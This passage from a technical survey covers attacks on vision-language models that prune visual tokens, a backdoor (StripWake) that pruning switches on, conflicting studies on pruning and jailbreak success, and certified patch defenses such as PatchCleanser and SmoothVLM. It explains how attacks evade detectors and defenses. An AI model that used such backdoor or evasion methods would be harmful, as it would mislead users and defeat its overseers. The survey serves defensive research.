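The weakness comes from using four fixed, public shifts of one image. The same altered pixels appear in every shifted copy, so an attacker can move all four of a token's ranks together. An attacker who could affect only one copy could move the token's average rank by at most 0.25. Random secret shifts would make the exact ranking harder to predict, but an attacker could average over likely shifts during optimization. Li and colleagues did not test random secret shifts.

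### Other attacks on pruned models

An attacker can also damage the tokens that the model is likely to keep, without trying to change the ranking. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this with the Compression-Aligned Attack (CAGE) in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*. They argue that ordinary attacks on the encoder can make a pruned model look safer than it is, because those attacks are partly aimed at tokens that the model will discard. CAGE does not need to know the pruning method or the number of tokens kept.

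Li and colleagues compared CAGE with CAA, CIRA and VEAttack, which is an ordinary attack on the vision encoder. All four attacks could take at most 4 steps, and the figures are averages over the four pruning methods and three benchmarks.

| Attack | Compression-specific failures | Failures with all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | 5.49% | 45.95% |
| CAGE | 5.92% | 50.20% |
| CAA | 3.24% | 3.32% |
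| CIRA | 20.35% | 6.92% |

CAGE looks weak in the first column because it usually makes the full model fail too, and those cases don't count as compression-specific failures. An attacker who doesn't care whether the full model also fails might prefer CAGE to CIRA. A relevance filter would offer little protection against an attack like CAGE, which works through the regions the filter is supposed to keep.

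CAA's low score is consistent with its earlier results. The limit here was an eighth of the original, and the researchers did not restrict the test to questions that required the image. CAA also targets FastV's ranking at one layer, but Li and colleagues tested the same images on methods that prune elsewhere.

*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose goal and level of access are similar to CIRA's. With changes of at most 2 steps, LLaVA kept 96.3% of its clean accuracy when it had all tokens. After pruning, it gave wrong answers to 22.1% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly. The corresponding figures for CAA were 89.8% and 15.7%.

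Changing the ranking accounts for only part of the 22.1%. A version of the attack that tried only to preserve the contents of important tokens, without trying to lower their attention, still produced a rate of 14.5%. Pruned models were apparently so fragile on these questions that small changes often caused errors even when the attack didn't target the ranking. The evidence that the new ranking caused the failures is clearer for CIRA, where removing the ranking objective reduced failures with VisionZip from 18.22% to 3.68%.

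Yan and colleagues also tested three detectors, each set to flag 5% of unattacked images. The detectors caught 2.4%, 13.4% and 49.7% of the altered images. The best one monitors activity in the vision encoder, projector and language model, so a check that examines only the input image may miss attacks that are detectable from activity inside the model.

### A backdoor that pruning switches on

The attacker may supply the model instead of the image. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants during training and later activates with a pattern called a trigger. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces StripWake, a backdoor that responds to its trigger only when the system prunes visual tokens.

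The attacker trains the projector and then publishes the altered model. On a captioning benchmark, the model produced the attacker's sentence for 0.26% of images with the trigger when it kept all its tokens. With each of seven pruning methods, none of which the attacker had used in training, the rate was between 92.6% and 99.8%.

Pruning strengthens the trigger by removing much of the image around it. The trigger covers about 5% of the image, or 29 of LLaVA's 576 tokens. If pruning keeps 64 tokens and 16 of them belong to the trigger, its share rises to 25%. The researchers call this context stripping. The model has also learned to treat the shorter input as part of the signal, so inspecting the model with all tokens present reveals little wrong.

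Since pruning tends to keep the trigger, a defender might delete the highest-scoring tokens that remain. Deleting them reduced the attack's success only gradually, because a few surviving trigger tokens were enough for it to work. As long as captions stayed within 10% of their original quality, more than half of the images with the trigger still produced the attacker's sentence.

Inspecting the model with pruning turned on was more useful. One detector, which looks for the attacker's target sentence, scored 0.50 out of 1 when the model had all its tokens, no better than chance, and 0.89 with FastV running. That detector needs to know the target sentence, but another that examines attention also improved, from 0.67 to 0.87. Developers should therefore test a model in the configuration they will deploy. NVIDIA, Intel and Tencent already include visual-token pruning in their software for running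 or compressing models, so a model tested without pruning can easily be deployed with it.

### From pruning to a defensive filter

None of these attacks targeted AMIA or another filter built for security. The figures depend on how much a system removes, and a defensive filter may remove much less than a pruning method. AMIA keeps 13 of 16 patches, whereas most of the pruning tests kept between 5% and 50% of the tokens. An attacker who wants to delete a particular piece of evidence therefore has to change AMIA's ranking far more than a pruning method's.

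CAA altered only the regions with the lowest scores, which a relevance filter should delete, and moved them into the kept set. The fewer regions a filter deletes, the less an attacker has to raise a hostile region's score for the filter to keep it.

CAA and CIRA also had an easier goal than some real attackers, because they only needed the model to answer incorrectly. The regions they promoted did not have to carry a message. A prompt injection would have to make the model both keep its region and follow an instruction. Research on how pruning affects jailbreaks has produced conflicting results.

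The score-gap condition applies to any filter that keeps the top $k$ regions, including one that uses embedding similarity. On ImageBind, the adversarial illusions attack raised similarity to a false label to 0.96, while correct labels averaged 0.29. If a false label starts no higher than a correct one, the attack moved the score by at least 0.67. Guaranteeing the ranking would require a gap of more than twice that, 1.34, which is far larger than ordinary scores provide. VisRAG-Ret, the model that AMIA uses, may be harder to move, but its developers would need to prove a much smaller limit on how far an attack can shift its scores before anyone could rely on its ranking.

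A filter like AMIA also removes regions before the encoder runs, so none of the deleted evidence survives, whereas some can with FastV. A developer who evaluates such a filter should record which regions it keeps before and after an attack, as well as whether the final answer changes, because the answer may stay correct even when the attacker already controls the selection.

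## Two studies of pruning and jailbreaks with opposite results

Jailbreaks such as those in FigStep put the harmful request in the image and use a prompt that refers to it. Pruning with even a perfect relevance score would keep that request, so one would expect text-guided pruning to have no effect on these attacks or to make them more effective.

Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that most token-pruning methods make jailbreaks succeed more often. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (Gu, Cui and colleagues, July 2026) reports that pruning makes models refuse more often, even though its method also discards the visual tokens that receive the least attention from the text.

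### More successful attacks on LLaVA-1.5

Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark that pairs written jailbreak prompts with images. The table shows the average attack success over all three and, in the last column, the average score on four ordinary benchmarks.

| Method | Ranks or merges tokens by | Tokens removed | Attack success | Ordinary tasks |
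|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | 0% | 54.0% | 64.5 |
| Random | Chance | 75% | 52.7% | 63.0 |
| TRIM | Prompt | 75% | 62.3% | 63.8 |
| FitPrune | Prompt | 75% | 63.1% | 64.3 |
| SparseVLM | Prompt | 75% | 62.7% | 61.8 |
| HiPrune | Image alone | 75% | 59.8% | 63.3 |
| PruMerge | Image alone | 75% | 61.9% | 61.1 |
| FasterVLM | Image alone | 75% | 63.2% | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-MQT | Learned queries | 99.3% | 46.8% | 57.5 |
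| LLaVA-Mini | Learned queries | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.6 |

Random pruning removes as many tokens as the six methods below it without raising attack success, so the increase must come from which tokens those methods keep. The tokens' relevance to the prompt is probably not the main cause. The three text-guided methods average 62.7%, close to the 61.6% average of the three that use only the image, and FasterVLM, which does not use the prompt, has the highest figure of the six.

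The last two methods merge the whole image into a few tokens instead of selecting a subset of its tokens. Both are separately trained models, so their lower attack success may come from their training rather than from how they compress the image.

### How removing background could amplify harmful content

Wang and colleagues explain the increase by attention. Before normalization, each visual token has a positive weight, the exponential in the attention formula. Let $S$ be the total weight of the tokens that carry harmful content and $N$ the total for harmless background. The harmful share of the attention on the image is

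$$\rho = \frac{S}{S + N}$$

Pruning methods tend to discard background and keep prominent objects. $N$ shrinks while $S$ stays about the same, so $\rho$ rises.

Suppose an attacker puts a poster with a forbidden request in the street photograph, and the image yields 100 visual tokens. Ten tokens cover the poster and have a weight of 4 each, and the other 90 have a weight of 1 each, so $S = 40$, $N = 90$ and $\rho = 0.31$. If pruning removes 75 background tokens, $N$ falls to 15 and $\rho$ rises to 0.73, even though the poster is unchanged. Randomly pruning 75 tokens would leave on average 2.5 poster tokens and 22.5 others, so $\rho$ would stay near $10/32.5 = 0.31$.

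In general, if pruning keeps a fraction $a$ of $S$ and a fraction $b$ of $N$, the new share is $aS/(aS + bN)$, which is larger than the old share exactly when $a > b$. By this formula, pruning should help if it removes a larger fraction of the harmful weight than of the background.

The formula leaves out attention on the text, and Wang and colleagues say this does not affect the conclusion. The omission doesn't change the direction of the effect, but it can greatly change its size. If the text tokens in the example have a total weight of 870, the poster's share of all attention rises only from 4.0% to 4.3%.

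### Evidence for the attention explanation

In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues varied how sharply attention concentrates while TRIM pruned the image as usual. They divided the image tokens' attention scores by a temperature $\tau$ before normalizing them, so a higher $\tau$ spreads attention more evenly. As they lowered $\tau$ from 1.9 to 1.0, the entropy of the attention, a measure of its spread, fell from 2.8 to 2.3, and attack success on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58% to 65%.

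This supports the explanation, with two reservations. First, the researchers left the text scores unchanged, so changing $\tau$ could also shift attention between the image and the text. Second, accuracy on a science benchmark varied between 60% and 69% during the experiment, compared with 69.5% for TRIM at its normal temperature of 1. Flattening apparently lowered accuracy by several points at some settings, and a model that reads an image less well may also follow fewer of the instructions in it.

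Comparisons between methods are less clear. Entropy was 3.39 without pruning, 3.20 with random pruning, and between 2.21 and 2.79 for the six selective methods. But among those six, FasterVLM had the highest attack success and the second-highest entropy.

In another experiment, removing the foreground lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 59.4% to 50.0%, while removing the background raised it to 65.9%. Both published scores for background removal match TRIM's to two decimal places, so they are probably the TRIM results and not from a separate test.

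Half the attacks still succeeded without the foreground. When random pruning removed 99% of the tokens, leaving about six, 34.9% of attacks still succeeded. Many of the successes on this benchmark therefore seem to depend little on the image.

The paper's case study suggests that pruning may also raise attack success by hiding the evidence that would have triggered a refusal, rather than by amplifying the harmful content. The image shows military hardware, and the prompt asks for the steps of the activity it depicts. With TRIM, the model gave a generic outline of product development, with research, design and prototyping, which counted as a jailbreak. With the researchers' repair added, the model recognized weapons and refused.

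### Safety-Aware Pruning

The repair, Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP), runs on top of an existing pruning method and needs no training. It has three steps:

- SAP looks for harmful tokens among those the pruning method kept. It multiplies the attention a token receives from the prompt by its cosine distance from a "safe" vector, which the model produces when it reads an instruction to answer safely. The ten tokens with the highest products count as harmful.
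- It brings back randomly chosen tokens that the pruning method discarded, and drops the same number of the lowest-ranked tokens. With 144 of 576 tokens kept, it swaps about 14.
- While the model writes its reply, SAP takes 60% of the attention on each harmful token and divides it equally among the restored ones. A harmful token with a weight of 0.10 keeps 0.04.

SAP lowered average attack success across the three jailbreak benchmarks from 62.3% to 50.2% with TRIM and from 61.9% to 44.8% with PruMerge. With SAP, all five pruning methods tested had lower attack success than the unpruned model's 54.0%. Performance on ordinary tasks changed by about two percent or less. Latency rose from 55.9 to 57.2 milliseconds, compared with 94.3 without pruning.

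The abstract's larger figure, a reduction of "up to 62%", comes from a version that also changes the prompt's text tokens. With FasterVLM, that version cut attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 72.0% to 10.3%. The version that changes only image tokens reached 54.6%.

Moving attention accounts for most of the reduction in attack success. With TRIM on MM-SafetyBench, attack success fell from 65.9% to 63.9% when only background was restored, to 53.6% when only attention was moved, and to 52.8% with both. Under the formula, restoring 14 tokens should have little effect on attack success. Restoring them mainly helped preserve usefulness. The score on the general benchmark MMBench fell from 66.9 to 63.2 without them, but was 67.3 with them.

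Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the pruning method nor SAP, and leave adaptive attacks to future work. They argue that such attacks would take a lot of effort because more than 100 pruning methods exist, each keeping different tokens. But someone attacking a particular product only has to account for the method that product uses. If that method is public, or the attacker can guess it, the existence of other methods offers little protection.

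### More refusals on Qwen2.5-VL

Gu and colleagues instead start from the idea that a language model learns to refuse harmful requests mainly from text. Visual tokens that fit poorly with its representation of text may therefore act as unfamiliar inputs and make its safety training less reliable. They call these tokens out-of-distribution, and their method out-of-distribution visual token pruning (OOD-VTP).

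The distance of visual token $j$ from the text is

$$D_j = -\max_{i \in R} a_{i,j}$$

where $R$ is the last half of the text tokens and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from text token $i$ to visual token $j$, averaged over heads. OOD-VTP removes the tokens with the largest distance. A visual token survives if at least one of the later text tokens attends to it strongly enough, so this is text-guided pruning under another name.

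Low attention does not prove that a token is unfamiliar to the language model, and Gu and colleagues call their score a proxy. As a check, they measured the cosine similarity between the visual tokens and the average text token. At layers 13, 15 and 17, the tokens OOD-VTP removed were less similar to the text than those it kept.

The researchers used 30% of each benchmark to choose where and how much to prune. They tried each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 25%, 50% and 75% of tokens removed, then tested the best combination on the other 70%. The table shows how often the model refused on that 70%. SafeBench consists of 500 typed requests in the FigStep style, and HADES combines typed text with generated and adversarial images.

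| Benchmark | No pruning | FastV | OOD-VTP | Layer and share removed by OOD-VTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 19.0% | 0.0% | 31.5% | Layer 13, 75% |
| HADES | 8.5% | 29.8% | 30.0% | Layer 2, 75% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 33.7% | 38.2% | 39.5% | Layer 11, 50% |
| Average | 20.4% | 22.7% | 33.7% | |

These rates come from searching the replies for phrases such as "I am sorry". GPT-5 mini also judged the replies, counting only refusals and scoring replies that missed the harmful intent separately. The average refusal rate by this measure rose from 40.0% to 50.1%, so the gain does not come from harmless replies to requests the model could no longer read.

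Almost all of OOD-VTP's advantage over FastV comes from SafeBench. On the other two benchmarks FastV did nearly as well.

### Why the layer might matter

On SafeBench, the pruning layer affected the refusal rate far more than the score used to rank tokens. When Gu and colleagues moved FastV from its usual early layer to layers 13–17 and kept its ranking rule, FastV's refusal rate rose from 0% to 29.5%. OOD-VTP reached 32.5% in the same comparison, so its own score added three percentage points.

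The researchers attribute this to text tokens gradually absorbing the parts of the image that fit with the text. The average distance between visual tokens and text is smallest in the middle layers, where poorly matched tokens should stand out. In deeper layers, all tokens become more alike and the distance grows again.

One of their examples suggests a simpler reason. The image contained a typed request for instructions on forging certificates. With 25% of the tokens removed, the model complied. With 75% removed, including many of those over the typed words, it refused and correctly gave counterfeit certificates as the reason. Information about the subject of the request must have reached the text tokens before the pruning. Early pruning, by contrast, may remove the words before the model has processed them, so it has no harmful request to refuse.

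This would also explain how a relevance filter can remove text that the prompt asks about. By the middle layers, the prompt's tokens may already carry the meaning of that text and so no longer attend strongly to it. The filter would then work because its score no longer measures relevance to the question.

The best layers are not always in the middle. For HADES the search chose layer 2, and for a second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, it chose layers 3 to 5 on all three jailbreak benchmarks. When the researchers fixed the layer at 14 for Qwen2.5-VL, the refusal rate was still 30.5% on SafeBench, but on MM-SafetyBench it was 35.6%, only about two points above the unpruned model.

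On LLaVA-OneVision, OOD-VTP raised the average refusal rate from 15.5% to 24.4%. Average pooling, which merges tokens without scoring their relevance, reached 21.3%.

Pruning mainly weakens a model's ability to read text. When OOD-VTP removed 75% of the tokens, Qwen2.5-VL's score on OCRBench dropped from 861 to 753 out of 1,000, while its score on the general benchmark MME hardly changed. A written safety instruction was much more effective than pruning, as it was in AMIA. The prompt-based defense AdaShield raised refusals on SafeBench to 72.0%, and adding OOD-VTP raised them to 93.8%.

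### Attacks on OOD-VTP

Few papers test this kind of defense against an attacker who knows the rule. Gu and colleagues ran this test in their appendix, along with two weaker ones.

One of these studies used CAGE, an attack that damages the tokens a model is likely to keep. It lowered accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images, from 60.3% to 39.2% without pruning, from 56.5% to 35.7% with FastV, and from 60.5% to 39.7% with OOD-VTP, so OOD-VTP did not reduce the damage to ordinary answers. On SafeBench, the refusal rate went from 19.0% to 16.4% without pruning, from 0.0% to 0.4% with FastV, and from 27.6% to 29.8% with OOD-VTP. These small changes are weak evidence about jailbreaks, because CAGE is designed to spoil the contents of an image, not to obtain harmful replies.

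The other used FORCE, which optimizes jailbreak images on one model so that they also work on others. Against unpruned Qwen2.5-VL, the transferred images succeeded on 11.0% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct and 2.7% of those in AdvBench. Pruning with either OOD-VTP or FastV reduced both rates to zero. Either method was enough to disrupt images made for another model, much as random black patches were in the AMIA tests.

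In the strongest test, the attacker has the model's parameters and the complete pruning rule. The attacker optimizes an image for up to 1,500 steps, stopping once the model's reply to an AdvBench request begins "Sure, here is". A separate model then judges whether the reply is harmful. The table shows attack success on Qwen2.5-VL-7B for different limits on how much the attacker can change each colour value.

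| Attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 58% | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| OOD-VTP, attack ignores it | 4% | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| OOD-VTP, attack accounts for it | 12% | 18% | 18% | 32% |

When the attacker knew the rule, the attack succeeded at least twice as often at three of the four limits and nearly twice as often at the other. OOD-VTP still stopped more than half of the attacks that worked on the unpruned model. Every figure is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 requests per setting. If so, 32% is 16 successes, with a standard error of about seven percentage points.

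The true rates against a determined attacker are probably higher. Even with no defense and no limit on pixel changes, the attack succeeded only 66% of the time, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed. This is probably because the attack stops as soon as the agreeable opening appears, and a reply can open agreeably but contain nothing harmful. Gu and colleagues also don't explain how the attack gets useful gradients through the hard cutoff between kept and discarded tokens.

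### What could explain the conflict

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Wang and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
| Pruning layer | Set by each existing method | Chosen to maximize safety on each benchmark |
| Tokens removed | 75% in the main tests | 50% or 75% in the jailbreak tests |
| Benchmarks | MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, JailBreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench, SafeBench, HADES |
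| Main measure | Harmful replies | Refusals |
| Attacker | Does not know the defense | The same, plus a white-box adaptive test |

The share of tokens removed and the attacker's knowledge probably don't explain the opposite results. Both studies removed similar shares, and their main results come from images made without regard to pruning. The benchmarks also overlap, since SafeBench uses FigStep's typed requests and both studies include MM-SafetyBench.

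The studies partly agree on typed requests. Wang and colleagues found that TRIM raised attack success on FigStep from 51.6% to 62.2%. Gu and colleagues found that all four existing compression methods made Qwen2.5-VL refuse less often on SafeBench, and that only pruning at selected layers made it refuse more often. The choice of layer is therefore the best-supported explanation for this part of the conflict.

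The results on MM-SafetyBench are harder to reconcile. TRIM raised attack success from 59.4% to 65.9% on LLaVA-1.5, while FastV raised refusals on Qwen2.5-VL without any special choice of layer.

The measures could account for some of the disagreement, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. Suppose an unpruned model gives 20 refusals, 54 harmful replies and 26 vague ones. If pruning changes these to 30, 60 and 10, refusals and successful attacks both increase. Neither paper publishes the full breakdown of replies that would show whether this happens.

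The same distinction matters when a method removes the most attended tokens. If those tokens carry the harmful content, the attention formula predicts fewer harmful replies, and Wang and colleagues did see fewer when they removed the foreground. Gu and colleagues removed the tokens closest to the text and saw refusals fall sharply. Both results make sense if a model that cannot read a harmful request neither fulfils nor refuses it.

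The choice of model cannot fully explain the opposite results, because pruning can also make LLaVA-1.5 safer. *SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with Wang and colleagues' study, removed the 10% of tokens furthest from a safety instruction in layers 7 and 8, then restored them for the later layers. Attack success fell from 51.0% to 1.6% on FigStep and from 52.3% to 1.2% on MM-SafetyBench.

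SafePTR does not show whether the layer or the choice of tokens was responsible for its result, since both differ from the methods that made LLaVA-1.5 less safe. It also removes tokens from the prompt and runs the safety instruction through the model alongside the request, so removing image tokens may account for only part of the effect. Chen and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to less than 1% of the tokens, but attack success on FigStep was 39.4% after they removed 2.5% and fell to 4.2% only when they removed 5%. Either the harmful content is spread across more tokens than they claim, or the score does not rank the harmful tokens first.

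### An experiment that could decide it

Li and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that compression can raise or lower robustness, depending on which visual evidence it retains. To find out what determines which happens, researchers would need to test both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on the same images, varying one factor at a time.

FigStep images would suit this because we know where the harmful text is. The researchers could keep the same set of tokens in every run and vary the layer at which they discard the rest. They could then fix the layer and compare tokens chosen by TRIM, by OOD-VTP and at random. For each run, they would record how much of $S$ and $N$ survived. One judge would classify every reply as a refusal, a harmful answer, a misreading or another harmless answer. The researchers should also run each input without pruning, as in Li and colleagues' attack tests, to show which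 replies changed.

If concentrated attention causes the harm, harmful answers should rise and fall with $\rho$ wherever the pruning happens. If the model needs several layers to process the request, keeping the same tokens should lead to few refusals when pruning happens at layer 2 and many when it happens at layer 14. A smaller first step would be to run OOD-VTP on LLaVA-1.5 and TRIM on Qwen2.5-VL with the same judge, which neither paper did.

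## Masks that ignore relevance: PatchCleanser and SmoothVLM

PatchCleanser, a defense for image classifiers, uses the same set of masks whatever the image contains, unlike relevance filters and GTM. For some images, it can prove that no patch up to a given size will change the classifier's answer. SmoothVLM masks random pixels to protect vision-language models, but its guarantee is much weaker.

### A mask for every patch position

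Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal presented *PatchCleanser* at the 2022 USENIX Security conference. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the defense and can put any content in one square patch anywhere on the image. The defender only needs to know the patch's maximum size.

PatchCleanser moves a square mask across the image in steps. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and each step is $s$ pixels, the mask must be at least

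$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide. At least one mask position then hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

If a patch covers two neighbouring cells in a strip of nine, and the mask moves two cells at a time, the mask must be three cells wide. Mask A covers cells 1–3, B covers 3–5, C covers 5–7 and D covers 7–9. Neighbouring masks share a cell, so at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is.

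In the main tests, images were 224 pixels wide and the defense used a six-by-six grid of masks. A patch covering 2% of the image is 32 pixels wide, so the formula gives masks 64 pixels wide, each hiding about 8% of the image. With larger steps between masks, the defense would need fewer of them, but each would hide more of the image.

### Two rounds of masking

The classifier first labels the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority, pairs it with every mask in the set, and labels the image again under each pair. If a mask's label stays the same across all its pairs, PatchCleanser returns that label. If none of these masks passes this test, it returns the majority label.

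Suppose the nine-cell strip shows the shop, and the correct label is "closed". Without an attack, the classifier says "closed" under every pair of masks. An attacker now puts a patch on cells 4 and 5, which only mask B hides completely. In the worst case, the classifier says "open" whenever any of the patch is visible:

| | With A | With B | With C | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask A | open | closed | open | open |
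| Mask B | closed | closed | closed | closed |
| Mask C | open | closed | open | open |
| Mask D | open | closed | open | open |

Combining a mask with itself changes nothing, so the diagonal shows the labels from the first round. Three masks give "open" and mask B gives "closed". Every label in B's row is "closed", so PatchCleanser returns "closed".

The table also contains the idea of the proof. B hides the patch in every image in its row and column, so the attacker can't change those labels. Even if the attacker could choose all the others, PatchCleanser would still be right:

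- The first-round labels can't all agree on a wrong answer, because B's label is correct.
- A dissenting mask with a wrong label can't pass the second round, because combining it with B gives the correct label.
- PatchCleanser can't fall back on a wrong majority, because B would then be a dissenting mask and would pass the second round.

The argument works for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, checking this takes 666 predictions, counting those with a single mask. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass. No attack within the stated limits can push accuracy on the test set below that figure, so it doesn't need an adaptive test to support it. The proof doesn't depend on what the patch contains, so it covers a small sign with readable text as well as optimized noise.

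### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

The certificate requires a clean image and its correct label. A deployed system usually has neither, so certified accuracy estimates how often the defense will hold but doesn't show whether a particular answer is safe.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that using the classifier's own label in place of the correct one doesn't solve this. Suppose a patch changes the classifier's label for an image that would have passed the check when clean. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the predictions disagree and the attacked image fails. PatchCleanser can still recover the correct label, but it can't certify it from the attacked image.

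MRCert combines up to four masks to certify some attacked images. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches 16 pixels wide. Among the images whose label the attack changed, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1%. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. However, fewer clean images pass MRCert's stricter check. With the same patch size, MRCert certified 57.8% of clean test images, compared with 63.5% for PatchCURE.

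### Certified accuracy since 2022

PatchCleanser greatly improved on earlier certified defenses because it works with any classifier, including large and accurate ones. The best earlier method in its comparison, PatchGuard, required a network in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image.

The table compares ImageNet results for a patch covering about 2% of the image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures for its own method and for PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout, a training method that hides parts of the training images.

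| Defense | Clean accuracy | Reported certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |

The undefended classifier used with PatchCleanser scored 84.8%, so the defense cost less than one point on clean images.

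CertMask has the highest figures, but its proofs don't guarantee the 75.5%. They show that enough masks (six in this test) hide each possible patch, but not that the voting rule then selects the right label. When the labels disagree, CertMask returns one that appears exactly six times or, if there is none, the most common label.

Suppose the classifier predicts the correct label under all six masks that hide the patch. If the attacker leaves one other prediction correct and changes the rest to the same wrong label, the correct label appears seven times and CertMask returns the wrong label. A real patch might not achieve this, but a certificate has to rule it out.

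CertMask also may not save computation in this setting. Lyu and colleagues emphasize that it needs only one round of masking, but their formula gives 1,176 masks here, whereas PatchCleanser needs at most 666 different predictions.

### Patch size, lost detail and model calls

PatchCleanser's guarantee weakens quickly as the patch grows. Certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide. If the real patch is larger than the defender allowed for, the guarantee doesn't apply.

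The method can defend against several patches, but it must then combine more masks. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch. The guarantee doesn't cover a faint perturbation across the whole image, because no mask in the set hides it.

PatchCleanser can't certify an image if one mask hides all the evidence for its label. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that this was a serious problem on German traffic signs, because masks over the centre often hid the digits or symbol that distinguished one sign from another. With a normally trained ResNet-50 classifier, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With a smaller network, it certified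 none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

Training the ResNet-50 on images covered by pairs of the defense's masks raised certified accuracy to 60.0%. With the defense applied, accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Saxena and colleagues tested 2,000 images and trained each model once.

Better training can't help when the hidden area contains the only evidence. If the answer to "Is the shop open?" appears only on a small notice and an attacker covers that notice with a patch, no defense can recover the answer from the rest of the image. This limits the use of masking for reading documents or screenshots, where one number may determine the answer.

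The number of model calls is another obstacle. PatchCleanser stops after 36 calls if all the first-round labels agree. Each mask whose label differs from the majority adds as many as 35 more. On ImageNet, the full defense took about 0.67 seconds per image on a graphics card that is now old. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

A vision-language model takes longer because it writes its answer one token at a time. Undefended replies took 3.28 seconds each in the GTM tests, so producing 36 of them one after another would take about two minutes. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

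### SmoothVLM: random pixels and a majority vote

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SmoothVLM to stop patches that make a model produce content the attacker chose. SmoothVLM makes several copies of the image and blacks out a random share of the pixels in each. The vision-language model answers every copy, and a separate language model judges whether each answer achieves the attacker's goal. SmoothVLM then picks an answer at random from the majority side and returns it.

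The defense relies on the attack being fragile. Sun and colleagues assume that if at least a share $q$ of the patch's pixels turn black, the attack fails with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. They also assume that blacking out pixels elsewhere lowers this probability by at most $\mu$. If $\alpha$ is the chance that the attack fails on one random copy, then

$$\alpha \ge (1 - \epsilon - \mu) \, P(\text{at least a share } q \text{ of the patch turns black})$$

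With $N$ independent copies, the chance that the attack fails on at least half is

$$1 - \sum_{j < N/2} \binom{N}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

For ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this is 99.4%. But if an attacker finds a patch for which $\alpha$ is only 0.2, this falls to 3.3%, and more copies would make the defense worse.

SmoothVLM describes its defense as certified, but its formula doesn't bound the success of every possible patch. It supports the fragility assumption with measurements on 300 adversarial images, and the proof doesn't rule out a more durable patch. PatchCleanser also relies on the classifier's behavior, but its certification step checks every required prediction for each image.

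SmoothVLM reduced attack success to between 0% and 5% on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The answers recovered the meaning of the original image in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases. SmoothVLM needed 10 to 20 model calls per image.

The voting judge, as defined in the paper, is hard to use in practice because it compares each answer with the text the attacker wants, which a defender normally wouldn't know. A general judge of harmful content could replace it for jailbreaks, but might miss an unwanted advertisement or a false answer.

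Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who averaged over random masks while optimizing the patch. These attacks rarely succeeded. In one published run of 8,000 steps, which took about 50 minutes on one A100 processor, the loss never reached the level needed for success. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one optimization method within that budget, though averaging over random masks did weaken ME-Net.

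The SmoothVLM paper argues that averaging would make some of these attacks take at least ten times as long, and it calls them intractable. But a determined attacker might accept several hours of computation for a patch that works repeatedly. The paper also acknowledges that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to perturbations across the whole image.

### Certificates for vision-language models

Randomized smoothing gives a real guarantee against small changes to the whole image. The system adds random noise to many copies and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the majority answer has probability $p$, no change shorter than

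$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Because the system estimates $p$ from samples, the guarantee also carries a small, known chance of error.

The method needs a finite set of answers, but a vision-language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes three solutions: a judge can classify each reply as harmful or harmless, a robot can choose from a fixed list of actions, or a language model can group replies that mean the same thing.

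Their proof allows for mistakes by the judge. If the judge puts a share $q$ of replies in the majority group and makes errors at rate $\epsilon$ in both directions, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

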